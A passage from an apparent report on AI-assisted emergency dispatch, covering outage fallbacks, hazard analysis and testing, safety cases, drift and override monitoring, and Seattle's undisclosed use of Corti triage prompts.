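| What the dispatcher knows | Chance of an arrest |
|---|---|
| The model is running | About 1 in 980 |
| The model is down | About 1 in 150 |
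| Nothing about the model's status | About 1 in 410 |

A dispatcher who is reassured by a blank screen will therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of more than two on average, and more than six when the model is down. A small indicator showing whether the model is monitoring each call would remove the ambiguity.

### Disasters and ordinary training data

Software can also keep running through a disaster but give poor advice. Blomberg and colleagues note that models are likely to do worse on data that differ from their training data, and almost every input in a disaster differs from those in an ordinary week. A service has months to notice gradual drift, but an earthquake changes the calls it receives within minutes, before anyone has outcomes to check.

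After a building collapse, 300 people may ring about one incident. If the software wrongly treats 5% of those calls as new incidents, dispatchers have to sort out 15 duplicates, but a looser rule for merging calls might also merge in a call about a heart attack in the next street. A travel-time model trained on normal traffic will route crews towards a fallen bridge until somebody enters the closure. Callers may describe crush injuries that hardly appear in past records, so a risk score learned from those records has little basis for ranking these patients.

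Lost communications are especially misleading because the worst-hit area may produce the fewest calls. A program that positions ambulances according to recent demand would then move them away from it. Software can check for this by comparing an area's calls with its normal rate. If an area normally produces six calls an hour, arriving at random, the chance of an hour with no calls is $e^{-6}$, or about 1 in 400. Straight after an earthquake, an hour without calls there probably means the phones are down, and a dispatcher should consider sending somebody to look.

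A service could turn off learned rankings whenever the call rate exceeds anything in the training data, and go back to a simple rule such as sending the nearest suitable crew. That is a sensible default, though an imperfect model may still do better than an exhausted dispatcher with 80 calls waiting. Only a test on records from past disasters could show whether it does.

### A workable fallback

When a system slows down gradually, there is no obvious moment to switch to manual working. Waiting prolongs the trouble if the system doesn't recover, but switching leaves staff with hours of paperwork to enter afterwards. The service should decide in advance when to switch. For example, the shift manager might have to switch if screens take more than ten seconds to respond for five minutes, or if several crews in a row are not where the map shows them. The second test covers a system that is running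 but has bad data, as London's did in October 1992. The service should also name a deputy, because in Auckland the shift manager was out of the room in a meeting.

If a system's recommendations are unreliable but its call records are sound, staff can stop using the recommendations and keep using the other functions. Before the crash of 4 November, London's control room was still using the computer to take calls and find addresses, but staff chose a vehicle by contacting the nearest station.

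In a complete outage, staff need a recent list of open incidents and vehicle positions that they can read without the system. A separate computer with its own power supply could print this list every five minutes. The latest copy would miss up to about 35 calls at London's New Year rate, or ten on a normal night, and staff could recover those from the call recordings.

Some outages last for weeks. Vermont took Valcour, its police dispatch and records system, offline on 17 November 2026 because of a security threat. Solsaa (2026) reports in *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage* that some departments were still using pen and paper in early December. Brattleboro's police chief said that the outage did not slow the response, but that officers arrived knowing less about the situation and the people involved. The state was considering returning to the system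 that Valcour had replaced, and planned to train staff on an interim system in January.

Switching back to the software after an outage needs as much care as switching away from it. London Ambulance Service's reviewers recommended a full checklist of data files and settings to verify before any return to service. They also wanted each paper form to carry a unique number that stays with the call, so that staff don't attach a record to the wrong incident. Vehicle recommendations should resume last, after dispatchers confirm each crew's status by radio, because the statuses in the computer date from before the outage.

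### Keeping the skill to work by hand

Dispatchers who accept the software's proposals every day get little practice at choosing vehicles without them, and some have never had any. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *OUC’s Risk Mitigation Infrastructure* (2026), an inspection of Washington's 911 centre, found that many of the employees interviewed were unsure whether a continuity plan existed. The centre had prepared training on operating the telephones manually during power cuts but had not given it to staff systematically. Its managers replied that all personnel have since taken part in exercises, most recently in March 2026.

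Practising on live calls slows the service down. London had been shutting its system down five times a year, which its reviewers called "generally unsustainable". They proposed an average of at least 2.5 shutdowns a year, enough for each of the five shifts to practise once every two years. If a fifth of the staff left each year (an invented figure), about 36% of a shift would never have taken part in a shutdown there by the time of its next one. By contrast, reviewers of London's contingency plans asked for planned shutdowns before events such as New Year's Eve.

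Training-room exercises do not put patients at risk. If 300 staff each practised for two hours every quarter, the service would pay for 2,400 hours a year, equivalent to about one and a half full-time posts. It would also have to update the forms and cards whenever the triage questions changed. Staff could replay the calls from a past New Year's Eve at full speed and practise under a heavy load, which they could not do in a live shutdown on a quiet night. The exercises would not test whether the radio channels could carry the extra traffic, so the service would still need an occasional live shutdown.

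## Testing, safety cases and monitoring

Before a service uses a recommendation system on live calls, someone should work out how its recommendations could harm a patient. Engineers call this hazard analysis, and it can start by examining a single line on the dispatcher's screen.

### How "send unit 12" could go wrong

Suppose the line is "send unit 12". The recommendation may be wrong, late, missing or misunderstood:

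| Failure | Example | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Unit 12's position is six minutes old, and it has since crossed the river | The patient waits ten minutes longer than necessary | The screen shows the age of each position |
| Late | During a storm, the software takes 40 seconds to rank the vehicles | Every patient waits 40 seconds longer | After five seconds, the screen shows a plain list in order of distance |
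| Missing | The software merges a new incident with an older one nearby | Nobody sends an ambulance | A call-taker confirms each merger |
| Misunderstood | The software proposes unit 12 to keep unit 7 in reserve, but the dispatcher assumes unit 12 is nearest | A patient in cardiac arrest waits for the more distant crew | The screen shows both travel times |

The analyst then examines the safeguards in the same way, because they can fail too. For example, call-takers who have to confirm 200 call mergers during a storm will stop reading them, so manual confirmation is weakest when the software is merging the most calls.

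Four established methods make this work more systematic:

- *Fault tree analysis* starts from a harm, such as "no ambulance reaches the patient", and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. It is good at finding combinations, and it allows the analyst to calculate probabilities.
- *Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* works forwards. The analyst lists every part of the system, asks how each could fail, and traces what would follow. It is thorough about single failures but can overlook combinations.
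- *A hazard and operability study (HAZOP)* applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to each step. The table above is a rough version. The guide words prompt people to consider failures that they would not have thought of unaided.
- *System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)*, which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, asks when an action would be unsafe even if every part worked. It suits cases like London's in October 1992, when the software mostly did what its designers intended.

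A small fault tree shows why combinations of failures matter. Suppose that the recommended unit is wrongly listed as free 2% of the time, an automatic check misses 10% of those errors, and the dispatcher misses half of the errors that get past the check. If these events are independent, the dispatcher sends an unavailable unit on 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1% of calls, or 1.5 times a day in a service that receives 1,500 calls a day. But the check compares a vehicle's status with its movements, and a dead terminal in the vehicle stops both from updating. If the check therefore misses 80% of the errors, the dispatcher sends an unavailable unit 12 times a day.

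Some companies now sell AI tools that draft hazard analyses. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a test of four language models in which only 19% to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios were valid, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed for an STPA. Newer models should do better, but Siddique's main objection would still apply. An engineer who starts from a draft tends to check what it contains instead of looking for what it leaves out. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort, but this has not been measured.

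The remedy is for people to do their own analysis first and then use the software to look for gaps in it. Siddique also says that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system, which is a good reason to have more than one engineer do the analysis.

### From past records to live calls

Nobody can confirm before launch that a hazard analysis is complete, so the service also has to test the system. It usually starts with cheap tests that put no patient at risk and moves on to expensive ones that show what happens in practice.

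Developers usually start by running the software on records of past calls that they did not use to train it, preferably later ones, and comparing its output with what crews found. This tests whether the software can recognise a cardiac arrest or predict a journey time under familiar conditions. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. One study in a review by Lee and colleagues reported 95% accuracy on 20 cases, or 19 correct answers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%.

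External validation, which means testing software on another service's data, shows whether it has learned something about patients in general or only the habits of one control room. The results can be hard to predict. *Current landscape and research gaps in artificial intelligence for ophthalmic nursing* describes an eye-care system whose diagnostic accuracy was 80.8% on its developers' own data and 71.8% at four other hospitals, while its triage performance hardly changed. Dispatch software must handle even more differences between sites, including triage questions, abbreviations and street names.

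Testers can use simulations to stage events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play both caller and dispatcher. The system covers 32 types of complaint and six types of caller, including several people who contradict one another. Four physicians rated 100 simulated cases and found that the dispatcher contacted the right other services in 94% and gave appropriate advice in 91%.

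Simulated callers may be easier to deal with than real ones, however. Li and colleagues used only five real 911 transcripts to shape their callers' speech, and automated analysis rated the emotion in the conversations as neutral 90.4% of the time. A neutral tone suits a dispatcher, but these conversations hardly test how well software works when somebody is screaming. Simulation is better for finding faults than for estimating how often they will occur.

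Testers can also corrupt the inputs on purpose. They might move the phone's position by 500 metres, delay vehicle reports by three minutes, cut off half the transcript, or list 5% of busy ambulances as free. They then count how often the recommendation changes and how often the software warns the dispatcher. The software fails if it recommends a vehicle with full confidence when half the vehicle positions are missing, but a changed recommendation isn't always a failure, since no program can find a caller from a wrong address. Some tests should combine these faults, since they would occur together in a storm.

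A silent trial runs the software on live calls without showing its output to operators. Testers can then find problems that are hard to see in tidy historical records, such as fields that call-takers fill in only after the ambulance has left. The nearest published example in dispatch is the group that received no advice in the Swedish MADLAD trial. For that group, Spangler and colleagues had the computer calculate and store each risk score but not display it.

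The length of a silent trial depends on how rare the errors are. If $n$ recommendations contain no dangerous error, the true rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. A service would therefore need 3,000 recommendations without a dangerous error to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous. A service with 1,500 calls a day could collect these in two days, but two ordinary days include no storm or network fault, so the trial should last months.

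The next stage is limited use, in which operators see the recommendations only for some calls or on some shifts. MADLAD, for example, left out patients who needed a lights-and-sirens response. The London inquiry also called for a stepwise introduction. The service should decide beforehand what result would make it stop, because after months of work everybody involved will want to continue.

Only a randomised trial can reliably show whether the system improves decisions, and its design has to suit the type of recommendation. A cardiac arrest alert mostly affects one call, so researchers can randomise individual calls. Vehicle recommendations affect later calls too, because sending unit 12 to one patient makes it unavailable to the next. If researchers randomised individual calls, dispatchers working without recommendations would be choosing from a fleet that earlier recommendations had rearranged.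 Randomising whole days or weeks largely avoids this, but it requires a much longer trial.

### Testing the dispatcher and the software together

Testing the software alone can lead to wrong conclusions about the service. In Copenhagen, the model detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more than those who did not. Tests therefore have to include the operator, the screen and the time available.

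In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers describe a test they designed, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants worked without AI, with an AI risk prediction, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both. When the predictions were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. The notes did not significantly change the effect of the predictions.

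An average across all predictions would hide the harm done by misleading ones. At the midpoint of each range, the gains would outweigh the losses as long as fewer than about 36% of predictions were badly misleading. A hospital could therefore measure an overall improvement while its nurses missed emergencies they would have caught without the system. Most participants were students and none was treating a patient, so the percentages may not apply in a control room. Tests of control-room systems should still report results for right and wrong recommendations separately.

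A test of whether dispatchers catch wrong recommendations must include enough of them to measure. If 2% of a system's recommendations are wrong, a test needs 2,500 simulated calls to include 50 errors. Researchers can plant more errors to save time, but dispatchers who see many errors will become more suspicious than they would be at work. Researchers can therefore use a test with many planted errors to find out whether dispatchers are able to spot a mistake, and a smaller number of long, realistic shifts to find out whether they are still looking for mistakes after six hours.

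MADLAD also shows that predicting a service's results from the model alone can be misleading. Spangler and colleagues' pilot data suggested that the model would pick the sickest patient 70.3% of the time and dispatchers 65.3%, a difference of five points. The trial instead compared dispatchers who saw the model's advice with dispatchers who didn't, and found a difference of nearly six points. Spangler and colleagues conclude that the expected effect carried over into practice, but the close match was partly luck, because they later estimated that the model alone would have beaten unaided dispatchers by almost ten points.

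### What researchers have tested so far

Few dispatch systems have gone through more than the first of these tests. In September 2026, Lee and colleagues published a scoping review of AI in ambulance call-taking and dispatch. They found 692 records from January 2021 to August 2026, screened 527 after removing duplicates, and included 18 studies. Eleven of the studies developed a model and tested it on data from the same source. None of the eleven reported independent external validation or a calibration assessment, and Lee and colleagues rated them all at high risk of bias.

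The only two randomised trials, in Copenhagen and Sweden, together showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes. Lee and colleagues had some concerns about bias in the Copenhagen trial and rated the risk of bias in the Swedish trial as high.

Of the remaining five studies, three used simulated calls or scenarios and two evaluated cardiac arrest software already in use. In one of those two, the software detected 86% of arrests and recognised them after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. In the other, the arrests the software missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers. Services that use such software should check calls with these features for missed arrests.

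The review also has limits. Lee and colleagues excluded conference papers and preprints, where much AI research first appears, and they did not register a protocol in advance. One reviewer rated the risk of bias, and the team added those ratings only after the journal's peer reviewers asked for them. A better-tested system may well exist outside the 18 studies, but that would not help a service considering one of the eleven models.

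Even a fair comparison with current practice may not show whether a model is better. In one of the studies, by Wang and colleagues, the model rated urgency correctly for 60.8% of patients and call-centre specialists did so for 47.6%. The model rated fewer patients too high (31.1% against 45.7%) but more of them too low (8.1% against 6.7%). For every 1,000 patients, using the model would mean 146 fewer unnecessarily urgent responses but 14 more underrated patients. The model is the better choice only if underrating a patient is less than about ten times as bad as overrating one.

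Calibration means that predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If software gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a critical outcome, about 200 of them should have one. Suppose only 100 do, and every other prediction is also double the true risk. The ranking of patients is still correct, because halving every number leaves the order unchanged. But a service that sends an advanced crew whenever the predicted risk exceeds 15% will send them to patients whose real risk is 10%, and may run out of advanced crews.

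Poor calibration can have little effect on sorting a queue but matter a great deal when setting a threshold or weighing one patient's risk against a delay for another. The Nanning risk score, which ranked patients well, was poorly calibrated in 2025. If calibration is wrong only for some patients, the ranking suffers too. For example, software that underestimates the risk of callers who speak through an interpreter will place them too low in the queue.

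### A safety case for an ambulance-ranking tool

Test results do not by themselves add up to a decision to go live. A safety case sets out why they are enough for a particular use. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. A short one for a tool that ranks ambulances might look like this, with invented figures:

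| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Dispatchers who use the ranked list send an unsuitable ambulance, because of a wrong recommendation, on no more than 0.5% of calls |
| Setting | One county's control room, lower-priority calls, at most 40 recommendations an hour per dispatcher; staff turn the tool off in a major incident |
| Argument | The tool is wrong on about 2% of calls, and dispatchers catch at least three quarters of those errors |
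| Evidence | A four-month silent trial measured the 2%; in simulated shifts, dispatchers caught 45 of 50 planted errors |
| Doubt | The dispatchers knew that the simulation contained errors |

The argument depends on how many of the errors dispatchers catch. If they catch 90%, as they did in the simulation, 0.2% of calls get an unsuitable ambulance. The limit is 0.5%, which would be reached if dispatchers missed one error in four. Because the simulation had only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate in it could be as low as 78%, which would still keep unsuitable ambulances within the limit.

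The doubt is more serious than the small sample. If dispatchers at work catch only 60% of the errors because they no longer expect any, unsuitable ambulances go to 0.8% of calls and the claim is false. To resolve the doubt, the service could add a few errors to routine training shifts without warning, and could also have reviewers look for errors that dispatchers accepted during limited use. Planting more errors in the same simulation would not resolve it, however many the dispatchers caught.

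Specialists call such a doubt a defeater. Hawkins distinguishes a rebuttal, which is evidence that a claim is false, from an undercutting doubt, which is a reason to think that the argument fails to support the claim. A log showing unsuitable ambulances on 1% of live calls would rebut the claim. The dispatchers knew about the planted errors, which undercuts the argument, but the claim could still be true. A rebuttal requires changing the tool or the claim, while an undercutting doubt may require only better evidence.

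Hawkins also recommends keeping the argument about risk apart from the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the testers' qualifications. Long safety cases often mix the two, which makes it hard to find the reasons patients should be safe. A separate part covers daily operation, so a shift manager can find the rule about major incidents without reading the statistics.

### Published methods and England's standards

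The best-known method for assuring the safety of a component that learns from data is AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed it at the University of York and describe it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). In its six stages, the team defines the component's role in the larger system, sets safety requirements for it, and then justifies the data, the training, the testing and the deployment. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to software that brakes a car for pedestrians, the process produces 34 pieces of evidence. A small ambulance service could not assemble this evidence alone, and most of it would have to come from the supplier.

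AMLAS concentrates on the learned component, but in dispatch much of the danger comes from addresses, screens and staff procedures. Habli, Hawkins and Paterson (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose building the argument around the whole system, with close attention to its setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) catalogues types of claim and argument, including claims that safety holds only under stated constraints. The ranking tool's claim is of this type because it excludes urgent calls and major incidents.

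*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to write a safety case for using cardiac arrest dispatch software from Corti, a Danish company, in the Welsh ambulance service. Two of the authors worked for Corti. The team planned to analyse the hazards, turn them into requirements for the model and its screen, and then test the software in a simulated control room, measuring workload and the time taken to recognise an arrest.

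Sujan and colleagues foresaw that, because few callers report a cardiac arrest in Welsh, the developers would have little Welsh speech to train the software on and few cases to test it on. Even if the software detected 14 out of 14 arrests, that would show only that it probably detects more than 80% of such arrests. A safety case could exclude calls in Welsh from its claim, but those callers would then have no alert to help them. The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* reports that the team completed the requirements for the clinical system and started the safety argument, but it does not present a finished case.

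In England, two standards make safety cases a normal part of introducing health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. A manufacturer must manage clinical risks throughout development and appoint a clinical safety officer. Its documents include a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. The log tracks each hazard from discovery through to monitoring, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*.

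The organisation that uses the software must assess the risks again in its own setting. This division of work suits dispatch because a manufacturer can show that its program ranks vehicles correctly from the data it receives, but only the ambulance service knows that crews in one valley lose radio contact or that two of its hospitals have similar names.

The standards are less useful for systems that learn from data. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them supported keeping the standards mandatory, but they found gaps on AI and on the way complex systems interact. They considered current compliance checks insufficient and wanted stronger monitoring after launch. NHS England's consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. Until a revision takes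 effect, a service that buys a learned model should add its own plan for detecting drift rather than assume that compliance covers it.

### Do safety cases confirm what their authors want?

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go live. Leveson (2011) is the most prominent critic of safety cases. Her central objection, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached and overlook the rest. The team behind the ranking tool might run its silent trial in a quiet season, or dismiss as unusual the five planted errors that dispatchers missed, and still write a safety case in which every sentence is true.

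The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, and the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed the key dangers. Hawkins recounts that Haddon-Cave called the document "virtually worthless as a safety tool" but also concluded that a competent one would have saved the aircraft. Both critics and supporters of safety cases can therefore cite the accident, which shows that a bad safety case can give false comfort and that the work involved in a good one is necessary.

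Supporters of safety cases accept much of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the assumption that engineers write safety cases only once a system is finished, but they call confirmation bias a credible concern. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

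Hawkins responds by making the search for objections part of writing the safety case. After each step of the argument, the writers look for reasons it might be wrong, while the design can still change. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) adds the countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording why the writers included or dismissed each doubt, so that a reviewer can check their reasons. For example, if the ranking team wrote "dispatchers will be just as alert at work", a reviewer could ask for the evidence.

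These procedures help only if someone seriously looks for flaws. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that, without a systematic method, the search for doubts can suffer from confirmation bias. An author who has to list ten objections can choose ten that are easy to answer. It would be better to assign the countercase to people who lose something if the tool is bad, such as the dispatchers who will have to use it or staff from a neighbouring service that would take the overflow calls.

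The main alternative to a safety case is a fixed list of technical requirements. This leaves less room for persuasion, because a regulator can check whether a backup server exists without weighing an argument. But a national list cannot include one county's bridges and radio blackspots, so a system can meet every requirement and still be unsafe there. A service can reasonably use a list for hazards that are the same everywhere and a safety case for local ones.

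### Monitoring after launch

A safety case describes a system at one moment. The system can lose accuracy afterwards as dispatch staff adopt new abbreviations, a hospital closes or a flu season changes who calls. This loss is called drift. Lee and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, periodic recalibration and control over which version is running.

Outcomes are the most informative thing to monitor, but they arrive slowly and in small numbers. Suppose that a model's sensitivity for cardiac arrest falls from 85% to 75%. The fall equals twice the usual chance variation only after about

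$$n = \left(\frac{2\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 51$$

arrests. During the Copenhagen trial, the model processed calls for about 70 arrests a month, so a service of that size would have enough cases in three weeks. A service with ten a month would need five months. If one caller in ten has a language barrier, the smaller service would need more than four years to detect the same fall among those callers.

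Results by group are therefore hardest to monitor in the services with the fewest staff to do it. Services that use the same software could pool their results if they record outcomes in the same way. A service can also monitor inputs and alert rates, which change sooner than recorded outcomes. If the share of calls that trigger an alert doubles within a week, or a field that call-takers used to fill in is suddenly blank, the service should investigate without waiting for hospital records.

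Spangler and colleagues checked MADLAD for differences between groups of patients. Once they took the risk score into account, a patient's age and sex did not help predict the vital signs that crews later found, so the score did not appear to overrate or underrate patients of a particular age or sex. Two of the 41 types of complaint, fever and difficulty breathing, did help. With 41 tests at the usual 5% level, about two would stand out by chance, but these two effects may be real because the early warning score used in the trial gives points for abnormal temperature and breathing.

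The same trial provides the best public record of drift monitoring in dispatch. A data monitoring committee tracked how closely the risk scores matched patients' later vital signs, regardless of whether dispatchers had seen the advice. After early signs of a possible decline, the researchers retrained the model on newer data on 1 December 2021 and updated it again on 1 June 2024, when the second region joined. Both updates changed the data but not the model's design.

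Spangler and colleagues found no steady decline between updates in the correlation between scores and vital signs. The average monthly change was zero to two decimal places, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.01. This is good evidence against a rapid decline but much weaker evidence against a slow one, because 30 months passed between the two updates. A loss of 0.01 a month would add up to 0.3 over that time, which is a large drop for a correlation. The trial also cannot show whether retraining helped, because no old version ran alongside the new one for comparison.

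The trial therefore tested three successive versions of a model. Its results are better evidence for regular monitoring and retraining than for any one version, so a service that installed the software but neither monitored nor retrained it could not count on the same benefit.

Retraining a widely used system carries its own risk, because the new data partly reflect the system's past advice. If the software wrongly ranks patients with abdominal pain low, they wait longer, more of them make their own way to hospital, and the ambulance records show few who needed treatment from a crew. A model retrained on those records would rank such patients even lower. This effect was probably small in MADLAD, because dispatchers ran comparisons on at most 4,207 of 51,782 eligible patients (about 8%) and saw advice for only about half of those.

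Each update also needs approval, since part of the evidence in the safety case concerns the old version. One way to test an update is to run both versions on the same 10,000 recent calls. If they disagree on 2%, clinicians can review those 200 calls to check whether the new version does worse for any kind of patient. AI Frontiers warns that a patch can introduce new weaknesses as well as fix old ones, so a named person should sign off each change, and the old version should be ready to restore within minutes. Small technical changes need the same treatment because they can cause failures weeks later, as in November 1992, when London's system crashed because of code that had been running for three weeks.

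Changes outside the software can also affect how the model performs. If the emergency service rewrites its triage questions, the model will receive answers unlike those it learned from, even if its code is unchanged. The person who approves software updates should know about such changes before they take effect.

### Judging an override

Staff notice some problems long before they show up in statistics. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* recommends tracking near misses, overrides and signs of alert fatigue, and giving nurses a way to report faults without fear for their jobs. In dispatch, a near miss might be a crew radioing just before they set off that they are on the wrong side of the river. Such reports describe what went wrong, but their number is a poor measure of safety because it rises when staff become more willing to report.

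Overrides are easy to count, but the override rate alone doesn't measure the system's quality or the dispatchers' discipline. Suppose dispatchers in each of two control rooms reject 20 of 100 recommendations, an override rate of 20%. In the first room, 15 of the rejected recommendations were wrong, so the dispatchers prevented 15 errors. In the second, only five were wrong, so the dispatchers rejected 15 good recommendations. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because the software may have improved or the dispatchers may have stopped checking its recommendations.

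Patient outcomes alone also cannot show whether overriding the software helps, because dispatchers tend to override on difficult calls, where patients are sicker. Suppose that 2% of patients come to harm when the dispatcher accepts the recommendation and 8% when the dispatcher overrides it. The second rate is four times the first, but overriding may still have reduced harm. If 12% of the patients in the second group would have come to harm under the software's choice, the dispatchers prevented a third of that harm. If only 5% would have, the dispatchers increased it.

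When a dispatcher overrides a recommendation, nobody can observe what would have happened to that patient had it been followed. If the system recommends unit 12 and the dispatcher sends unit 7, unit 12's tracked position allows a fair estimate of its journey time, but it doesn't show whether its crew would have found the house or treated the patient differently.

The difficulty is smaller when the choice is between patients. In MADLAD, crews or hospital staff eventually measured most patients' vital signs, regardless of who got the first ambulance, so the researchers could see which patient had been sicker. The comparison is still imperfect because the patient who waited had more time to get worse or better before being measured.

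A service can still learn much about its overrides. Dispatchers can give a reason with one keystroke, such as "crew lacks skill" or "road closed", and these reasons also reveal constraints missing from the software. Every month, reviewers can judge a random sample of calls, including ones where the dispatcher accepted the recommendation. They do this without knowing which option the software proposed or how the patient fared. If they knew the outcome, they would tend to blame whichever choice preceded a death.

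The service can also randomise close decisions. When two ambulances would arrive within a minute of each other and the dispatcher has no preference, the computer can choose at random between the software's first and second options and record the result. Over thousands of calls, the results show whether the first option is better on average than the second. They do not cover calls where the dispatcher feels strongly that the software is wrong, and a service could hardly justify choosing at random in those cases.

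## Legal duties and public accountability

Callers cannot tell whether a service has tested its software, or even whether software is listening to them. Seattle's fire department used a recommendation system on live 911 medical calls for more than two years before the public learned of it. When reporters asked in spring 2026 whether the system had helped patients, the department had no figures to give.

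### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

In February 2022, Seattle began transferring some 911 callers with minor problems to a nurse line in Texas. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a video consultation, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance.

The city changed AMR's contract at the same time. Previously, AMR generally faced penalties if its ambulances took more than an hour to arrive. The new terms exempted ambulances that a nurse orders, and the city stopped tracking how long they take. A diverted caller who turns out to need an ambulance can therefore wait for hours without the city knowing.

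*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) traces the Seattle Fire Department's dealings with Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen cardiac arrest model. The two signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019, and the department says it first used Corti's AI only to check completed calls. Live prompts began in December 2023. The AI now monitors every 911 medical call and, when it classifies one as suitable for the nurse line, displays a message on the dispatcher's screen, which the dispatcher can ignore without penalty.

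These prompts recommend only a less urgent response, so following a wrong one is more dangerous than following a false alert in Copenhagen. Someone who needs an ambulance is referred to a nurse by phone instead. The nurse can correct the mistake by ordering an ambulance, but there is no time limit for it to arrive.

A 2024 Corti news release quoted the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, crediting the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026 a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32%. Corti added that the increase was in line with the department's protocols. The corrected figure measures only the change in dispatchers' behaviour. The extra callers may have been people with minor problems whom dispatchers used to overlook, or people who should have had an ambulance. Finding out which would require records of what happened to them, and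 the department had no outcome measures it could share.

The department wanted the prompts to make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. A general rise can widen such differences. If one dispatcher diverts 10 of every 100 similar callers and another diverts 20, and both rates rise by 32%, the gap grows from 10 callers to about 13.

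Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that "we have now validated that this AI system can work", and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. The published results don't support that step, because the prompts missed one of their stated aims and nobody has shown that they divert the right people.

The department's main defence is that its dispatchers make every decision. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, called the department's use of AI conservative and said patients' confidential information was not at risk. Corti said its role was to support dispatchers' work, "not replace or override clinical judgment", and that it may not use Seattle's data to train models for other customers. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, defended the nurse line itself by citing a rapidly rising call load and a limited number of units, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026).

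In 2019, long before launch, a city technology officer warned the department in a memo that AI could reproduce bias in life-or-death decisions, and recommended safeguards, including a plan to inform the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*, published in November 2026, reports that these recommendations apparently led to almost no action. The memo covered disability and race as well as accent, according to EMS1.

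Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022) examined the same department's computer-aided dispatch program for the city auditor under this ordinance, but the Corti prompts never had such a review. An article in The Urbanist on the city's AI pilots listed Corti as completed and described it as analysing audio from non-emergency calls, so readers would not have learned that it was analysing emergency calls.

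A second Corti product, which transcribes conversations between paramedics and patients, has more public safeguards than the one that influences who gets an ambulance. Under the six-month pilot described in Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), crews tell patients about the software beforehand, patients can refuse it, and a crew member checks the transcript before anything enters the medical record. The city published this assessment in August 2026, after the newspaper reports.

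The city council's public safety committee questioned the department in September. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the prompts but gave no details. By November, experts were calling on the city to suspend the prompts until it had completed a public evaluation.

### A death that came before the prompts

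Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 with severe knee pain on 8 April 2022, two months after the nurse line opened and 20 months before the live prompts began. A dispatcher transferred her to a nurse, who ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours. She called back four times. The ambulance came more than ten hours after her first call. By then she was not answering her phone, and the crew left after three minutes. Her body was found six weeks later.

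Her estate sued the city and AMR in 2025, and some summaries have since linked the case to the AI. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists "at least one wrongful death lawsuit" among the results of the system's use, though it gives December 2023 as the start date. The database labels this text as AI-generated. By the department's dates, the system started after her death in 2022 and cannot have contributed to it.

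Corti's chief executive has written that AI has provided "real-time, data-driven support" in cities like Seattle since 2019, which makes the dates less clear. The department's account is more specific, and Beekman's reporting of the lawsuit gives no sign that a prompt appeared on Hogan's call. Her case is evidence about the nurse line, and shows how badly a diversion can go under contract terms that still apply to the callers the prompts help select.

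### The European Union's AI Act

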